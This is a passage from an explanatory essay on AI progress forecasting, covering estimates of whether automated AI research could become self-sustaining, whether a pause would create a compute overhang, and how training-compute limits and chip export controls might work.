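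When they measured computing in plain FLOP, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can replace chips very easily. They then measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Training runs had grown so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP had become much cheaper. This measure gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

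If σ is 2.58, runaway progress on fixed chips is possible as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find. If σ is near zero, runaway progress would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, so much easier that even a fixed human staff could cause it. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

The data are too thin to decide between the two, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every company and year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate by Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, puts experiments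 at 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, or nine times as much as the final training runs. An error of a constant factor in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would.

The data also don't cover what happens after a breakthrough. If the new algorithm learned as efficiently as a person, the largest companies could run hundreds of full-scale experiments, at least until developers scaled it up to fill their clusters. Developers did this within a few years of AlexNet. Whitfill and Wu in effect assume that they always do, because better algorithms don't change the number of large experiments a company can run in their model.

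### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, avoid having to know σ. They ask whether AI progress would speed up by itself if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which contribute more to research, which finds better algorithms. Progress speeds up if the gain that comes out of this loop is larger than the gain that went in:

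return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the long-run percentage improvement in algorithms for each 1% increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while the companies' staff and experimental computing have also roughly tripled.

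The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining the results of many tests. Historically, a tenfold increase in training compute has raised a model's score by about 15 points. If better algorithms work just as well as more compute, a 15% improvement in efficiency is worth about one point. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

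The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point, compounded. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. At that rate, each gain in algorithms would lead to a further gain only a little more than half as large, and progress on fixed chips would slow down.

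The gap between 9% and 15% is not very informative, because each number could easily be wrong. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research as a whole also speeds up less than people's own tasks do, since it needs chips too. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest models have probably added more per point than earlier ones.

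The threshold is just as uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. Those values would lower the threshold to between 13% and 8% per point, so 9% could be enough. The paper also warns that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must.

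Even a loop that passes the threshold might stay above it only briefly. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a part that AI can't improve. Perfecting the other half would only double overall efficiency. Some evidence suggests that AI agents run out of easy gains when they do research. In METR's test based on the race to train a small GPT-2, agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 in labour for each 1%.

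All these numbers describe language models, and a new algorithm could change every factor in the formula. They are evidence that current methods wouldn't lead to runaway improvement on a fixed stock of chips, but they are weak evidence about Byrnes's scenario, which doesn't need the loop of AI speeding up AI research. He thinks the important jump will already have happened by the time an AI can speed up that research greatly. The loop might also lead to the breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to improve test scores could find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

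### Would a pause make later progress more sudden?

If extra chips make a breakthrough more abrupt, stopping AI research while factories keep making chips might be a mistake. Altman's 2023 remark about a "compute overhang" is a version of this argument. Jeffrey Heninger gives a fuller version in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). If governments banned all progress in AI for five years and then lifted the ban completely, developers could immediately train much larger models than before, and several years of progress might arrive at once. Safety researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between.

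If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 120 times as large after five years. How much that growth matters depends on how much computing power the new algorithm needs. If Byrnes is right, there are already enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies, and most of the danger exists even without a pause. If one copy needed 10^23 FLOP/s, today's chips couldn't run even one at human speed, but the chips available after a five-year pause could run about 35.

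Heninger doubts that the chips would accumulate like this. Most of this hardware is useful mainly for AI, so a ban would remove the reason to buy it, and chip makers would probably invest less in improving it. Investors and researchers would also move to other fields, and the researchers would be slow to return. Governments also seldom lift a ban completely. After American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, a conference the following year replaced the ban with strict guidelines, some of which remain.

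A reader of AI Impacts objected that AI may differ from most technologies because its bottleneck is computing, which will keep getting cheaper even if developers pause work on the largest models. The objection is plausible for a short pause, since it would take time to stop building the factories and data centers already under construction. It is less convincing for a pause of many years, because spending on AI now funds much of the progress in chips.

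Heninger also looked for past cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress in a technology while an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly. He went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 case studies by AI Impacts.

The closest match was the land speed record, which rose little between 1939 and 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the Second World War, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite return to the earlier trend before another pause. Few people were trying to break the record, so someone might have used a jet engine sooner if more money had been at stake.

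Alcohol also seemed promising, because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general kept improving. Heninger couldn't find suitable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that the price fell suddenly. Readers discussing *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* considered the US navy between the world wars. Its apparent catch-up probably had more to do with international politics than with better technology, and other great powers' navies didn't show the same pattern.

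Heninger concludes that catching up after a pause is at least uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. But his search is weak evidence about what happens after a complete ban ends, because few of his graphs seem to include one. He may have found no clear example mainly because governments rarely stop a fast-moving technology and then change their minds.

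Heninger also excluded the cases most like a missing algorithm, because he was studying the effects of policy. The capacity of optical cables grew steadily, stalled, and then rose rapidly back to its old trend. The delay came from the technology itself, since the next generation of cables needed three changes at once and most earlier ones had needed only one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. These cases are still evidence that progress can be abrupt when a technology is held back by a missing idea, although neither shows a jump as large as the one Byrnes expects.

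A pause could avoid the problem by covering chips as well as research. In 2010, Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law but doubted that anyone would want to. Byrnes thinks even a pause on AI research would fail to stop the researchers who worry him most, because they test new ideas on small models and publish them openly. Some of them already present their work as a safer alternative to language models, so a campaign against language models could help them.

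### Limits on training compute

Some proposals would limit the size of training runs instead of stopping research. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is also Cotra's figure for the computing a brain does in a human lifetime. If a new algorithm learned as efficiently as a person, the largest legal training run would be just big enough to produce a human-level machine. Byrnes's figures imply a sixteenth of that amount. He expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train such a machine once the method is known, and he thinks monitoring large data centers would help only slightly.

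A limit on computing could also prevent the discovery, but only if finding the algorithm takes large experiments. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations he studied would have been possible with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, which suggests that many discoveries would still be made under a limit.

The limit would work better if most gains depend on scale. The draft agreement assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve in five years what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, about half the compute used to train Grok 4. The proposal therefore includes a ban on some AI research, although it says such bans are normally a bad idea. But part of that improvement probably depended on ever larger runs, which the limit would prevent. At 1.3-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues'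 curves imply for very small budgets, the same run would match less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP today. Nobody has measured the rate at a fixed budget of 10^24 FLOP. Forethought concludes that a research ban would be less necessary than its supporters believed.

Scale dependence would also weaken the opposite policy, in which governments let training runs grow but try to hold back better algorithms. A plan called *AI 2040* proposes increasing training runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this is possible, because larger runs would make each scale-dependent improvement more obvious to anyone who tries it.

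Export controls on chips work similarly to a limit on training. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that they slow a country's progress by making it harder to find and test methods that work only at scale. The controls don't stop progress, because other improvements help at any scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million on better chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1. But DeepSeek had a large cluster, and its most useful methods, such as mixture-of-experts, work best in large models.

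Tom Davidson, who developed the later version of Cotra's forecast, objects that researchers can often predict from smaller experiments what will work in a large model. He notes that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed, even though the largest runs have become so big that there are fewer of them. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal an effect that depends on scale. If so, a limit that applies only to the largest runs would not affect most of the search for new methods.

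How long a limit protects people also depends on which abilities are dangerous. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers who spend a fixed amount on training with developers who spend exponentially more each year. Both benefit from better algorithms and cheaper chips. The developers with fixed spending eventually catch up on abilities that have a maximum, such as answering every question on a test correctly, but those with growing spending may stay ahead for ever on abilities that have no maximum, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete.

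A limit on training runs would put every law-abiding developer in the same position as the small ones. If the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, better algorithms will probably get them there eventually, so the limit would only delay it. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, legally or not, the limit would not stop people from running copies of it on chips they already own.
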